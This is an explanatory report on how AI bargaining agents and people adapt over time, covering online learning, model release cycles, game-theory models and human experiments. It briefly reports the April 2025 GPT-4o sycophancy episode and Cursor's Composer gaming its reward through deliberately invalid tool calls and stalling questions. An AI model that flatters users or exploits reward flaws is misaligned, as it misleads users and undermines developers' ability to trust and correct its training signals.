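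The calculation is valid only if the data come from the current version of the model. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can take the next step. When Jain wrote, this took between one and a half and two hours. The resulting model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate.

By March 2026, Cursor was doing something similar with Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that each cycle collects billions of tokens (the pieces of text that models process) from real use and converts users' reactions into rewards. Cursor then adjusts the weights, tests the new version for loss of quality and releases it. A cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison with the earlier version, the rate at which users kept the model's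 edits rose by 2.28 per cent, and the rate of dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent.

Online learning of this kind passes two of the three tests more clearly than private memory does, because a change persists in the weights and reaches every user of the new version, including people who gave no feedback. But the weights change in response to whatever the developer rewards, which may not be the agent's share of a bargain.

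Suppose a seller's agent can ask 100 or 80 for an item that costs the seller 60. Buyers accept 60 per cent of the high offers and 90 per cent of the low ones. If training rewards acceptance, the agent learns to ask 80. If it rewards profit, the agent learns to ask 100, which earns an average of 24 per offer, compared with 18 for asking 80. Both agents might update every five hours, yet only the second learns to hold out for the higher price. Neither of Cursor's accounts concerns bargaining, so this example extends their method. It shows why the length of the update cycle alone is a poor guide to who will gain.

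### When approval changed ChatGPT

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT that it had trained on user approval. The update flattered users, validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, a tendency AI researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI had to withdraw it within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the change to several alterations that had each looked beneficial alone, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the alterations weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thinks the ratings probably made the problem worse because people sometimes prefer agreeable answers. It also saw users' stored memory add to the problem in some cases, but had no evidence that this happened generally.

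Before release, automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead and completed the release within about a day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and spent the following day or so restoring the earlier version.

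OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or about one every ten weeks, each with new training. This was not online learning in the sense of Cursor's five-hour cycles, but the case shows that feedback from individual conversations can change how a model behaves towards everyone. A model that gains approval by agreeing with users may also come to yield more readily in bargaining, although OpenAI's account doesn't cover negotiations.

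### Why developers rarely update general models this way

In 2025, Jain called Cursor's approach unusual and wrote that most other providers released a new model only every few months. Updating a general model could disrupt a much wider range of behaviour than updating one that completes code.

Testing is one obstacle. OpenAI checks an update with automated evaluations, safety tests, experts who try out the model, and trials with a small number of users. After the sycophancy episode, it added tests for that tendency and planned an optional trial phase for some updates. Automated tests can fit into a five-hour cycle, but careful expert judgement probably cannot.

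Models can also exploit flaws in the reward. Composer once learned to make deliberately invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor discarded those examples and the model avoided a penalty. Another time, it put off risky edits by asking questions, since it could not lose points for code it had not written. Jackson and colleagues corrected both rewards. A negotiating agent trained only on completed deals might similarly learn to avoid difficult customers.

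Users could exploit such a system too. Under the simplified reward for code suggestions, the model shows a suggestion only if its acceptance rate is above 25 per cent, so it would show one that 30 per cent of users accept. If a fifth of all feedback came from accounts that reject everything, the measured rate would drop to 24 per cent and the model would stop showing the suggestion to anyone. Buyers could try to lower a seller's prices in the same way, by agreeing to refuse its first offer.

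Training a network on new material can also make it lose abilities it had before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning researchers try to prevent this, mainly by mixing older examples into the new training data, limiting changes to weights that matter for earlier skills, or leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of added weights.

In their study of memory, Liu and colleagues trained such an addition on reasoning about long-term benefits in one game and attached it to a small model, Mistral-7B. With 80 rounds of history, cooperation rose by 15 to 79 percentage points across the four games, three of which were not in the training data. The model did not lose its general ability on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. But this was a single round of training, so it does not show that a model could take in daily updates for years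 without losing some ability.

Experiments with populations of neural networks also show that conventions can form through weight updates alone. *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (2026) reports on groups of 10, 100 and 1,000 networks that trained as they communicated. After an average of 100,000 interactions each, the networks succeeded in 96 to 99 per cent of their exchanges, and they scored about the same on using shared conventions at every group size. Groups of language models with fixed weights can agree on a letter within a few encounters each, but they start with far more knowledge and face a simpler task.

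Deployed systems usually differ from these populations because one developer updates a single set of weights for all users. That may change, since Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations. Such a version would carry what it learned from one company's staff over to their colleagues, but to nobody outside the company.

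## What do fine-tuning and new releases change, and what happens in between?

A general-purpose language model usually keeps the same weights for months between releases. During that time, people keep learning how the model bargains, but its weights don't change in response to them.

### What stays fixed in a deployed model

A company that builds an agent usually runs it on a developer's model, which it picks by name. Some names refer to a snapshot, a single version with fixed weights, and often include a date, as in claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. Other names are aliases, which the developer can redirect to a newer version. Google Cloud's auto-updated aliases, such as gemini-2.0-flash, switch to each new stable version when it comes out. An agent that uses an alias may therefore bargain differently from one day to the next, even though the company running it has changed nothing.

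An agent's behavior can also change while its model stays frozen. The company can at any time rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each conversation. In O'Neill and colleagues' conquest games, rewriting the agents' instructions was enough to make them win more often.

Some companies also fine-tune a model on their own data or rewards, which gives them a private version with slightly different weights. OpenAI is phasing out this option on its self-serve platform. Since May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model there cannot start, and from 6 January 2027 the remaining customers will not be able to create new fine-tuning jobs. A company with a fine-tuned negotiating agent on the platform will then be able to keep running it until the underlying model shuts down, but not to train it further. Companies can still train models whose weights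 are public.

### How long does a version last?

According to *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. OpenAI's minimum is six months for generally available models, three months for specialised variants and sometimes only two weeks for previews. In practice the notice can be shorter. On 14 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later.

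The table combines the developers' retirement dates with release dates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI capabilities.

| Version | Released | Next version in the same line | Retirement date | Time in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | Opus 4.1, after 11 weeks | 15 June 2026 | 13 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | Opus 4.5, after 16 weeks | 5 August 2026 | 12 months |
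| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | Sonnet 4.6, after 20 weeks | 30 November 2026 | 14 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | GPT-5.1, after 14 weeks | 11 December 2026 | 16 months |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | GPT-5.2, after 4 weeks | 1 April 2027 | 17 months |

A model's successor usually arrives within a few months, but the old version stays available for a year or more. Some versions last much longer, such as the August 2024 snapshot of GPT-4o, which will have run for 29 months when it shuts down. Previews can be shut down much sooner. Google released an agent preview in May 2026 and shut it down on 5 October that year.

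The lead in capability changes more often than this. Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one index and records which model has the highest score. GPT-4 led for 352 days after its release in March 2023. As of June 2026, seventeen models have led since then, for a median of about seven weeks each. Some of these changes may not be real, because Epoch counts any increase in the estimated score, including differences within the margin of error.

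Seven weeks is a poor estimate of how often an agent's behaviour changes, because a new record-setting model does not replace the one a given person is dealing with. When Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, a shop whose agent ran on GPT-4 still had the same agent. Many releases are also irrelevant to bargaining. In early November 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* listed two image generators and a cybersecurity model within two days.

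Users of the same model may lose it at different times. GPT-4o left ChatGPT's menu on 13 February 2026, according to *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026), but companies could keep using it in their own software for another 11 months. A company that waits until its model is retired to switch may also skip several versions. Anthropic recommends that users of Claude Sonnet 4.5 move to Sonnet 5.5, so someone who bargains with such a company's agent may never encounter Sonnet 4.6.

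### A learning rate of zero

In the replicator equations, a frozen model is a group with a rate of zero. Suppose it insists in a fixed share x of its bargains, whatever people do, and people adapt to that share. If two yielders each get a payoff of k = 1.5, people do better by yielding when x is above one third and by insisting when it is below.

If the model insists half the time, people earn 1 on average by insisting and 1.25 by yielding. They learn to yield, and the model earns 2 when it insists and 1.5 when it yields, or 1.75 on average. If the model insists only a fifth of the time, people earn 1.6 on average by insisting and 1.4 by yielding. They learn to insist, and the model earns nothing when it insists and 1 when it yields, or 0.8 on average.

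| How often the model insists | What people learn to do | Model's average payoff | People's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Insist | 1 | 2 |
| 20% of the time | Insist | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 50% of the time | Yield | 1.75 | 1.25 |
| Always | Yield | 2 | 1 |

Below the threshold of one third, insisting more often lowers the model's payoff, because it causes more conflicts without persuading people to give way. At the threshold, the payoff jumps from about 0.67 to 1.67 because people switch from insisting to yielding. A small difference in how a developer trained the model could therefore decide which convention people settle into.

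A frozen model keeps its position, good or bad, but can't adjust to earn the most from it. In the earlier run with k = 1.5, the slow group began with half its members insisting and ended with all of them doing so, which earned it 2. A model frozen at one half earns only 1.75. One frozen at one fifth would earn more if it never insisted.

The payoffs matter as much as the model's policy. With k = 0.5, the threshold is 0.6, so people would learn to insist against a model that insists half the time. The model would earn 0.5 and people would earn 1.

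### The weeks after a release

A release can change x for every copy of a model at once, but people's habits change more slowly. Suppose people have learned to insist against a model that insists a fifth of the time, and its successor insists half the time. People still insist at first, so the two sides clash more often. The model's average payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.5, and people's falls from 1.6 to 1. The model's payoff rises to 1.75 only after people have learned to yield.

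An operator who compared the two versions during the first weeks would conclude the more demanding one was worse. An operator could also overrate a less demanding version. If a version that insists a fifth of the time replaces one that insists half the time, people still yield at first, so the model's payoff falls only from 1.75 to 1.6. It falls to 0.8 after people notice the change. The machine in the bar game avoided this problem by giving people time to adapt before evaluating a rule.

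Several versions are usually in use at once, which can delay the change. Suppose the old version insists half the time and the new one a fifth of the time, and people cannot tell which they are dealing with. They respond to the average rate of insisting, so they go on yielding as long as the old version handles more than about 44 per cent of the bargains, which keeps the average above one third. Below that share, people do better by insisting against both versions. The convention could change months after the release, when enough companies have switched.

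These calculations assume that a model insists at random. A real model responds to what the person says, and people who find a phrase that makes the model yield will use it.

### Training a model to bargain

Fine-tuning can change a model's bargaining a great deal if the reward depends on the outcome. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B to buy products from a seller played by another copy of the same model. The buyer had a private budget, B, and the seller a private cost, C. After a deal at price P, the buyer's reward was

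R = (B − P) / |B − C|

If the buyer's budget is $50 and the seller's cost is $30, for example, a price of $35 earns the buyer 0.75, its share of the $20 that the two sides could divide. The buyer earns 0 if there is no deal, and loses 1 if it offers more than its budget or replies in the wrong format. In some cases the seller's cost was higher than the buyer's budget, so the buyer's best option was to walk away.

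Before training, the model tended to make a first offer close to its budget. In one test it had $56 to spend, offered $50, and raised its offer straight to $56 when the seller asked for $60. After training, it opened at $10 for the same product and bought it for $30.

In the first 12 rounds of training, the buyer's opening offers fell because lower prices earned more. They became so low that the seller kept walking away, and the buyer had to raise them. In the second half of the 60 rounds, its offers fell again, but it had become better at keeping the seller in the conversation, and about 90 per cent of possible deals went through.

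After training, the buyer's share of the gain in completed deals rose from 24 to 84 per cent on products it had not seen, and its completion rate rose from 73 to 92 per cent. GPT-5.4 with a high reasoning setting, the best of the other models tested, got 44 per cent of the gain. When GPT-5.4 was the seller, the trained buyer completed only three quarters of its deals, but its average reward was 0.41, more than twice GPT-5.4's average as a buyer.

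The seller's policy stayed the same throughout training, so in terms of the insist/yield game, the buyer was learning against a fixed opponent. It won because that opponent could be talked down. It got a much smaller share, about 13 per cent, from a seller instructed to refuse nearly all offers, although the other models got less than 2 per cent.

Human sellers would adapt, unlike the fixed seller. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) lists a changing opponent as one of the complications of training models to negotiate, because the experience a model learned from goes out of date. A buyer that always opens at $10 would probably get less from human sellers once they expected it.

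Training also doesn't necessarily make a model more demanding about everything. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators* (2026), small models became more selective about what they conceded. In one negotiation over several resources, the agent gave away too much in 13.6 per cent of games, down from 17.3 per cent, and strongly protected its own interests in 24.2 per cent, up from 17.3 per cent. In a haggling game based on Craigslist, training on examples taught the model to open low, and later training on rewards taught it when to hold to an offer. The examples supplied the tactics and the rewards selected among them, much like variation and selection in the evolutionary models.

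Fine-tuning of this kind can therefore pass all three tests for adaptation that changes a convention. The change persists in the weights until the base model retires. It spreads to every agent the company runs on its private version, though not to other companies' agents. It responds to payoffs if the company rewards the agent for them. If a company fine-tunes its agent for politeness alone, the change still persists and spreads, but it doesn't respond to payoffs.

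### How much does bargaining change between versions?

Developers seldom train general releases on negotiation outcomes, but a new release may still bargain differently from the previous one. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The table shows how often some of these models cooperated in games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

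| Developer | Earlier versions | Later versions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, small models | GPT-4o mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 mini 38.5% | GPT-5 mini 6.3%, GPT-5 nano 1.5% |
| Google, Flash models | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash 56.8% |

In one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, people cooperate about 37 per cent of the time. Within a few releases, one developer's models went from cooperating less than people to cooperating more, while another's did the reverse.

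The decline at OpenAI is partly due to model size. GPT-5 nano is the smallest model in its family, and the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 per cent of the time. But cooperation also fell across the three mini models, which are more comparable, from 50.3 to 6.3 per cent. By Affonso's own figures, a company moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini would see defection rise from about 50 to 94 per cent. That is less than double, not the 33-fold increase he warns of, but it would still be a large change for anyone who had learned to rely on the older model's cooperation.

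How a model reacts can also change. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in most rounds of a ten-round game but never in the last, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Anthropic's two most capable models in the study still cooperated more than half the time in that round. Someone used to Gemini 3 Pro would misjudge how the Anthropic models play the last round, and vice versa.

Bargaining varied much less than cooperation. When models played each other, they demanded between 32 and 51 per cent on average, whether or not they were cooperative elsewhere. But even a modest shift in demands can upset an established split. If a model always claims 40 per cent, a person does best to claim 60. If the next version always claims 50, a person who still claims 60 gets nothing until they adjust.

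In Affonso's study, the nine most capable models played only against simple programs, with one trial per combination of game and opponent, and no model played against people. The results also cannot show which part of training caused a difference.

Other studies also found differences between versions, but no common trend. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o's choices between ways of dividing goods were closer to people's than those of other GPT versions. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025), the GPT model accepted offers as low as $1 in all 100 of its simulated ultimatum games, and three of the four models tested would accept lower offers than people would. Models also don't always follow instructions to be greedy. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors* (2025), Claude Opus 4.8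 was told to be greedy but still proposed an even split to responders described as fair or greedy, though it kept about 90 per cent when the responder was described as selfless. An agent with the same system prompt may therefore bargain differently after an upgrade.

Some changes are probably side effects of training for something else. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) found that models trained to reason contributed less to a common pool than might be expected from their greater ability. Developers train models to reason mainly so that they can solve harder problems. In the evolutionary models, a shift in bargaining that arose this way would count as mutation, even if it reached millions of users in a day.

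### What does the next version learn from?

Whether releases adapt to bargaining depends on what shapes the next version. The most common way to adjust a model's behaviour is preference training, in which people compare answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. These people are usually not party to any bargain, and they may well prefer a polite concession to a firm refusal. That would fit Liu, Chen and colleagues' observation that ready-made models often give in within a few turns and sometimes reveal their price limit.

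Developers also write down how a model should behave, and Anthropic's constitutional AI trains models to follow written principles. Affonso suspects that constitutional AI explains why Anthropic's models resemble each other more than OpenAI's do, though he cannot test it. Such principles can change how a model bargains if they mention fairness or loyalty to the user. Payoffs affect the principles only if developers look at how bargains turn out and revise the text.

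Companies keep or retire versions for commercial reasons. Anthropic says it retires models to make room for new ones, and GPT-4o had fallen to 0.1 per cent of daily traffic when OpenAI announced its removal from ChatGPT. Users who are attached to a model may resist its removal. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports one critic's argument that GPT-4o had become so good at pleasing people that they fought to keep it.

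Payoffs could still influence new models through customers' choices. A shop might try two models as sales agents and keep the one that earns more profit. If many shops did this, developers would have a reason to build better negotiators. This pressure is probably weak, because customers also choose models for many other tasks. A developer may also serve both the shop and its buyers, and it doesn't receive either side's share of the bargain.

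Finally, a developer may train the next version on conversations with the current one, as OpenAI's rules for personal chats allow. The effect depends on which conversations the developer selects. Suppose a model insists half the time, k is 1.5 and everyone has learned to yield to it. The next version copies the model's behavior in past conversations, and the developer gives some of those conversations more weight than others.

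| How the developer weights past conversations | Current version insists | Next version | Version after that |
|---|---|---|---|
| All equally | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| By what the model earned | 50% | 57% | 64% |
| By what the person earned | 50% | 40% | 31% |

In the second row, insisting earned the model 2 and yielding earned it 1.5, so the new share of insisting is (0.5 × 2)/(0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5), or 57 per cent. Each release works like one generation in the evolutionary models. In the last row, people earned more when the model yielded, so each version yields more than the one before. After two releases, the model's share of insisting is below one third, and people do better by insisting themselves. If user ratings roughly follow what users earn, preference training could make models yield more without anyone intending it.

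Real training mixes many sources and goals, so only the direction of these changes is informative. Experiments in which programs do select strategies by payoff suggest that it also matters whose payoff is used. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) cites one in which prompts collapsed into defection when selection favoured successful individuals but stayed cooperative when it favoured successful groups.

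A release passes the tests of persistence and spread, since its weights stay in use for months and every copy shares them. It mostly fails the test of responding to payoffs. In the terms of the finite-population model, a general-purpose model updates every few months to well over a year, depending on when its users switch, and selection on its bargaining is very weak. When a company fine-tunes its own agent on profits, selection is strong, and the agent can update as often as the company is willing to retrain it.

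## How fast do people adapt, and how can the two speeds be put on one clock?

People who deal with a frozen model can learn from every bargain, but experiments only partly support the common claim that they therefore learn continuously. Groups of people can settle on a convention in about twenty rounds, but they often stop changing once a habit works, and some people never change at all.

### Naming a face

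In *The Spontaneous Emergence of Conventions*, Centola and Baronchelli (2015) had groups of people play a naming game over the internet. Partners each named a picture of a face, which stayed the same throughout the game. Each earned 50 cents if their names matched and lost 25 cents if they didn't. Players saw only their own choice and their partner's, and did not know how many others were playing.

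In the groups of 24 where anyone could meet anyone, one name had spread to more than 60 per cent of the players by round 12, and everyone was using it by rounds 20 to 22. Groups of 48 also agreed on one name, and a single group of 96 did so in about as many rounds as the groups of 24.

In other groups, each player had only four possible partners. Some of these groups began faster, with half of all pairs matching as early as round 4. But after 25 rounds, no more than three quarters of pairs were matching, and on average only a third of the players used the most popular name. Small clusters had settled on different names, and their members had little reason to change a name that usually worked with their neighbours.

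How fast people learn depends on whom they meet, and early speed predicts the final result poorly. The mixed groups needed a few more rounds than groups of 24 language models playing a similar game, which agreed by about round 15. Letting people choose any name doesn't seem to explain the difference, since people who chose from a list of ten got similar results.

### From one partner to the next

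By round 22, people who had never met in the mixed groups were using the same name. A habit learned with one partner had carried over to all the others. The design made this easy because players couldn't identify their partners and so couldn't keep a separate habit for each. Outside the laboratory, a customer may haggle with one shopkeeper but never with another.

Carry-over also matters when a group's members change. In *Experimental emergence of conventions in human dyads*, pairs of people solved a new coordination problem by forming a convention, even without communicating. The study also examined how conventions passed from people who knew the solution to people who didn't, as they would have to when newcomers replace a group's older members.

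People can also pass on a habit in words. In an experiment from *Preservation and loss of algorithmic structure in experimental diffusion of joint-action norms* (2026), 58 pairs played two blocks of eight rounds. They could chat for up to five minutes before each block, and at the end they wrote down the strategy they had used. Someone who reads that description can start with a strategy that took its writer 16 rounds to work out.

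What a person learns in one conversation with an AI agent should carry over fairly easily to the next, as long as the model and its instructions stay the same. A phrase that won a discount on Monday will probably work on Friday with a different copy of the model. It may fail with another company's agent, whose model or instructions differ.

### Two players against six

In *On the emergence of minority disadvantage*, Mohseni, O'Connor and Rubin (2019) had people play a bargaining game with unequal shares to test whether a small group does worse merely because its members meet the other group more often, as happens in Bruner's model.

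The researchers ran 14 sessions, ten online and four in a laboratory, with eight people in each. A program put two people in a minority and six in a majority, and matched each minority member with a majority member every round. The minority members played all 100 rounds. The majority members played about 33 each and waited in between. The researchers did not tell participants about the groups.

Each player chose 4 or 6. If both players in a pair chose 6, they got nothing, and otherwise each got what they chose. The researchers left out an even split because people in laboratory experiments are strongly drawn to fairness. Everyone earned $7 plus their average payoff from five rounds picked at random, and a session usually took less than half an hour.

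Choosing 6, which is a way of insisting, gives a higher payoff than choosing 4 when fewer than a third of the other side insist. The insist/yield game has the same threshold at k = 1.5, where the slower group has the advantage. In simulations with matching group sizes, the majority got the better convention 65 per cent of the time, though Mohseni and colleagues warn against taking that number seriously.

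In the first 20 rounds, the two groups chose 4 about equally often, with a gap of 2 percentage points. In the last 20, the minority chose it 69 per cent of the time and the majority 50 per cent. The researchers had predicted that the gap would grow.

The evidence that group size has an effect is suggestive at best. The minority chose 4 more often than the majority in nine of the 14 sessions, and a result at least that lopsided would occur about one time in five if group size made no difference. The case for an effect therefore depends on the size of the gaps. The minority chose 4 more often by more than 0.25 in seven sessions, while the majority did so by that much in only one.

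Mohseni and colleagues report a p-value of 0.04 for the final gap, but their test counts only differences in the direction they predicted. A test that counted both directions would give about 0.08 with the average gap they report, or just under 0.05 with their session-by-session figures, which average 0.21. They calculate that an experiment of this size would detect a true gap of 0.19 only 58 per cent of the time, and they call the result suggestive rather than conclusive.

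The groups also stopped well short of the conventions in the models, where one side always insists and the other always yields. Majority members often chose 4 even when most of the minority had learned to yield. Mohseni and colleagues suggest that these majority members disliked unequal results or wanted to avoid risk. They may also have had a simpler reason, which is that they had almost nothing to gain by learning to insist. If 69 per cent of the other side choose 4, choosing 6 earns 4.14 on average, compared with a certain 4. Minority members faced a majority that insisted half the time, so they earned 4 by yielding and an average of 3 by insisting. At these average rates, a minority member would earn about 3.7 per game and a majority member about 4.1.

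Some people did not adapt at all. Some chose 4 from the beginning and never tried 6, even when 6 would apparently have been the better choice. Others kept choosing 6 to their own disadvantage. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people learn continuously.

All 14 sessions had two people against six, so the experiment can't show whether the disadvantage grows with the size of the majority, as it does in the models. It also can't show what happens when people know which group they belong to, or when an even split is possible.

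### Is a possible explanation enough?

Feiten (2023), in *The Map/Territory Relationship in Game-Theoretic Modeling of Cultural Evolution*, argues that none of three possible defenses gives strong support to models of this kind as researchers currently use them. The models might resemble real societies closely enough in structure, experiments might confirm them, or they might at least explain how discrimination could arise. The criticism goes back to a 2022 conference paper. The weak statistics of the experiment with two players against six are consistent with Feiten's view that experiments don't strongly support the models.

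O'Connor had defended a more modest use of the models before this criticism appeared. In *Modeling Minimal Conditions for Inequity* (2017), she argues that a model can show that a few common conditions are enough to produce inequity, even if it doesn't match the real causes. That matters to anyone trying to remove inequity, because other causes may remain after the present ones are gone. In *Using math to understand inequity* (Oxford University Press, 2020), she calls the experiment "not definitive" and says that models cannot establish for sure whether an effect is really at work. They are useful because they suggest possibilities to test. Without them, she writes, there would have been no reason to test whether belonging to a small group is a disadvantage.

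This is a reasonable defence of using the models to raise questions. It gives much less support to using them for forecasts, such as a forecast that an AI agent will get the better share because its developer updates it slowly. Forecasts need evidence that the people and agents involved learn roughly as the model assumes, and so far there is little.

### Giving up money to train a machine

People may also change how they bargain because an AI is learning from them. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments in which people responded to ultimatum game offers from other people or from an AI. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to play the game.

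According to WashU, where the three researchers worked, each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, who played for $1 to $6. Those who believed they were training an AI were more likely to hold out for a fair share, even when it cost them money. They kept doing so after the researchers told them their decisions no longer trained anything. The researchers had studied this behaviour in an earlier paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, and also examined whether people keep it up when they do not benefit from the training.

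The participants changed their behavior when they heard what their choices would be used for, before any payoff could have taught them to. The change lasted at least for a while, but it reduced their immediate earnings, so it counts as a response to payoffs only if one includes the fairer offers a trained AI might make later.

The experiments involved small sums and a single game. If people also behave this way outside the laboratory, they may be able to influence a model's next version by what they refuse today, but only if the developer trains it on those refusals.

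### Four ways to count time

Twenty rounds, half an hour and a 26-week release interval are hard to compare directly. One could use at least four clocks to compare them.

The first measure counts rounds, in which each side makes one choice. It suits a single game, but the amount of adjustment within a round varies between games. In the experiment from *The Formation of Social Conventions in Real-Time Environments*, each player steered a figure on a screen towards one of two targets, and only the final positions counted. Players failed to coordinate in fewer rounds when they could change direction at any moment. They may respond to each other several times in one such round, whereas in a round of the naming game each player makes one guess without seeing the other's.

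The second clock counts meetings with the other group, which drive Bruner's effect. In the sessions with two players against six, a minority member had met the other group as many times by round 33 as a majority member would have by the end. Both groups may have learned equally fast per meeting, in which case the minority adapted faster only because it met the other group more often.

The third clock is calendar time, which release schedules follow. It has little to do with experience. The minority members had 100 meetings in half an hour, but a person who bargains with an AI agent five times a week would need 20 weeks to have as many. People may also learn differently at the two paces, because they can forget a good deal between conversations that are days apart.

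The fourth is the turnover of a group's strategies, or how quickly its mix of insisters and yielders changes (x′ in the replicator equations). It is the most useful of the four for predicting a convention, but also the hardest to measure. Converting the other three into it requires an estimate of how often a meeting causes a lasting change.

### A sum with 130 conversations

No experiment has put people and AI models on a common clock, so this example uses invented numbers to show how the conversion works. Suppose a model stays in service for 26 weeks before its users switch to the next version. A million people each have five conversations a week with it, with six offers and replies in each conversation.

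| Clock | One person | The frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds | 780 | 780 million |
| Meetings with the other side | 130 | 130 million |
| Calendar days | 182 | 182 |
| Chances to change strategy for good | 130 | None before the next release |

The model has a million times as much experience as any one person, but that experience changes nothing before the release unless a company fine-tunes the model or gives its agents a shared memory.

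A person's 130 conversations are only chances to learn. Let q be the probability that one conversation permanently changes the way a person bargains. After n conversations, the share of people who have changed is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The number n may also be much smaller than 130, because most conversations with an AI agent involve no bargaining. If one in ten does, a person bargains 13 times in 26 weeks, fewer than the twenty or so rounds the mixed groups needed to agree on a name.

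| Chance that a bargain changes a person's habit (q) | People changed after 13 bargains | People changed after 130 bargains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 12% |
| 1% | 12% | 73% |
| 5% | 49% | Over 99% |

Nearly everyone could have adapted by the next release, or almost nobody. The share depends on how often people bargain with the model and how much they learn each time, and neither is well known. A year between releases would give people twice as many chances to learn, but the share would be just as uncertain.

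The formula also assumes that every bargain has the same chance of changing a habit and that nobody changes back, which makes learning look smoother than it probably is. People in the experiments often learned early and then stayed with what worked, which suggests that q is high at first and falls later. On the other hand, learning to deal with a frozen model may be easier than agreeing on a name with 23 other people, because the model's habits don't change.

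### Heavy users, firms and newcomers

Treating everyone as an average user can badly overstate how many people change their habits. Suppose q is 1 per cent and a tenth of users bargain with the model five times a day, three tenths five times a week, and the remaining six tenths six times in the 26 weeks. The average is about 134 bargains per person. If everyone had that many, 74 per cent would have changed their habits by the end of the interval. With these unequal groups, only about 35 per cent would have, because nearly all the heavy users change long before the end and most of the occasional users do not change in that time.

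Counting the model's bargains instead of people gives a very different result. Heavy users are a tenth of the people but take part in about two thirds of the bargains. By the end of the interval, people who have changed their habits would account for about 90 per cent of the model's bargains. A company that judges its agent by recent conversations will mostly see how its most experienced users behave.

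Firms can learn faster still if their employees share what they find. At a q of 0.1 per cent, a single person with 130 bargains has a 12 per cent chance of changing their approach within 26 weeks. In a firm where 200 people each bargain with the model five times a week, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one of them finds a better approach in the first week and can tell the others.

A steady stream of new users, by contrast, slows the turnover of people's habits, unless experienced users pass on what they have learned. Someone who starts using the model halfway through the interval has 65 chances to change instead of 130, so at a q of 1 per cent the probability that they change by the end falls from 73 to 48 per cent.

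## Which timescale governs when several run at once?

When a person bargains with an AI agent, the agent's offers, its notes, the person's habits and the model's weights all change at different rates. Researchers often simplify such systems by separation of timescales. They hold the slow process fixed, find where the fast process settles, and then work out how the slow process changes, assuming the fast one settles again after each step. Under this assumption, the slower side in a bargain in effect moves first and the faster side replies.

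### When does slowness amount to moving first?

*Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) expresses the idea in two equations, one for a leader and one for a follower:

x₁′ = −τ · Df₁

x₂′ = −D₂f₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the two sides' choices, f₁ and f₂ are the costs they try to minimize, and τ is a number close to zero that makes the leader slow. D₂f₂ is the slope of the follower's cost with respect to its own choice, and the follower moves in the direction that lowers that cost. The leader's slope, Df₁, combines the direct effect of the leader's choice on its own cost with the indirect effect through the follower's response.

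Being slow benefits the leader only if its changes include the indirect part, so that they depend on how it fares after the fast side has responded. In the bar game, two players who each treated the other's number as fixed would have ended at the Nash outcome whatever their speeds.

Evolution can meet this condition without foresight. *A Slowly Evolving Host Moves First in Symbiotic Interactions* (Damore and Gore, 2011) models hosts and their symbionts, organisms that live in or on another species, such as the bacteria in the human gut. In the model, each host meets only its own subpopulation of symbionts. If the symbionts evolve much faster than the hosts, the two species end up where they would if the host chose first and the symbionts then responded. The result extends to games with a continuous range of choices and to games with more than two players.

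The insist/yield game shows how this could work. If a host insists, its symbionts soon all yield, because yielding earns them 1 and insisting earns them nothing, so the host earns 2. If a host yields, its symbionts soon all insist and it earns only 1. Hosts that insist therefore leave more offspring. This holds for any value of k, the payoff when both sides yield, because each host's symbionts adapt to that host rather than to the average host. In the earlier models, k decided whether slowness helped, because insisters and yielders in one group faced the same opponents.

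Damore and Gore found that moving first helps the slower-evolving side in mutualisms and harms it in antagonistic relationships. For example, a fast-evolving parasite that gains by matching its host's type has time to match any host, so the host would do better to change last.

*Adaptation and enslavement in endosymbiont-host associations* (Frean and Abraham, 2004) models a prisoner's dilemma between two species. The species that adapts faster becomes highly cooperative, while the slower one gives little in return.

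### When the platform is the faster side

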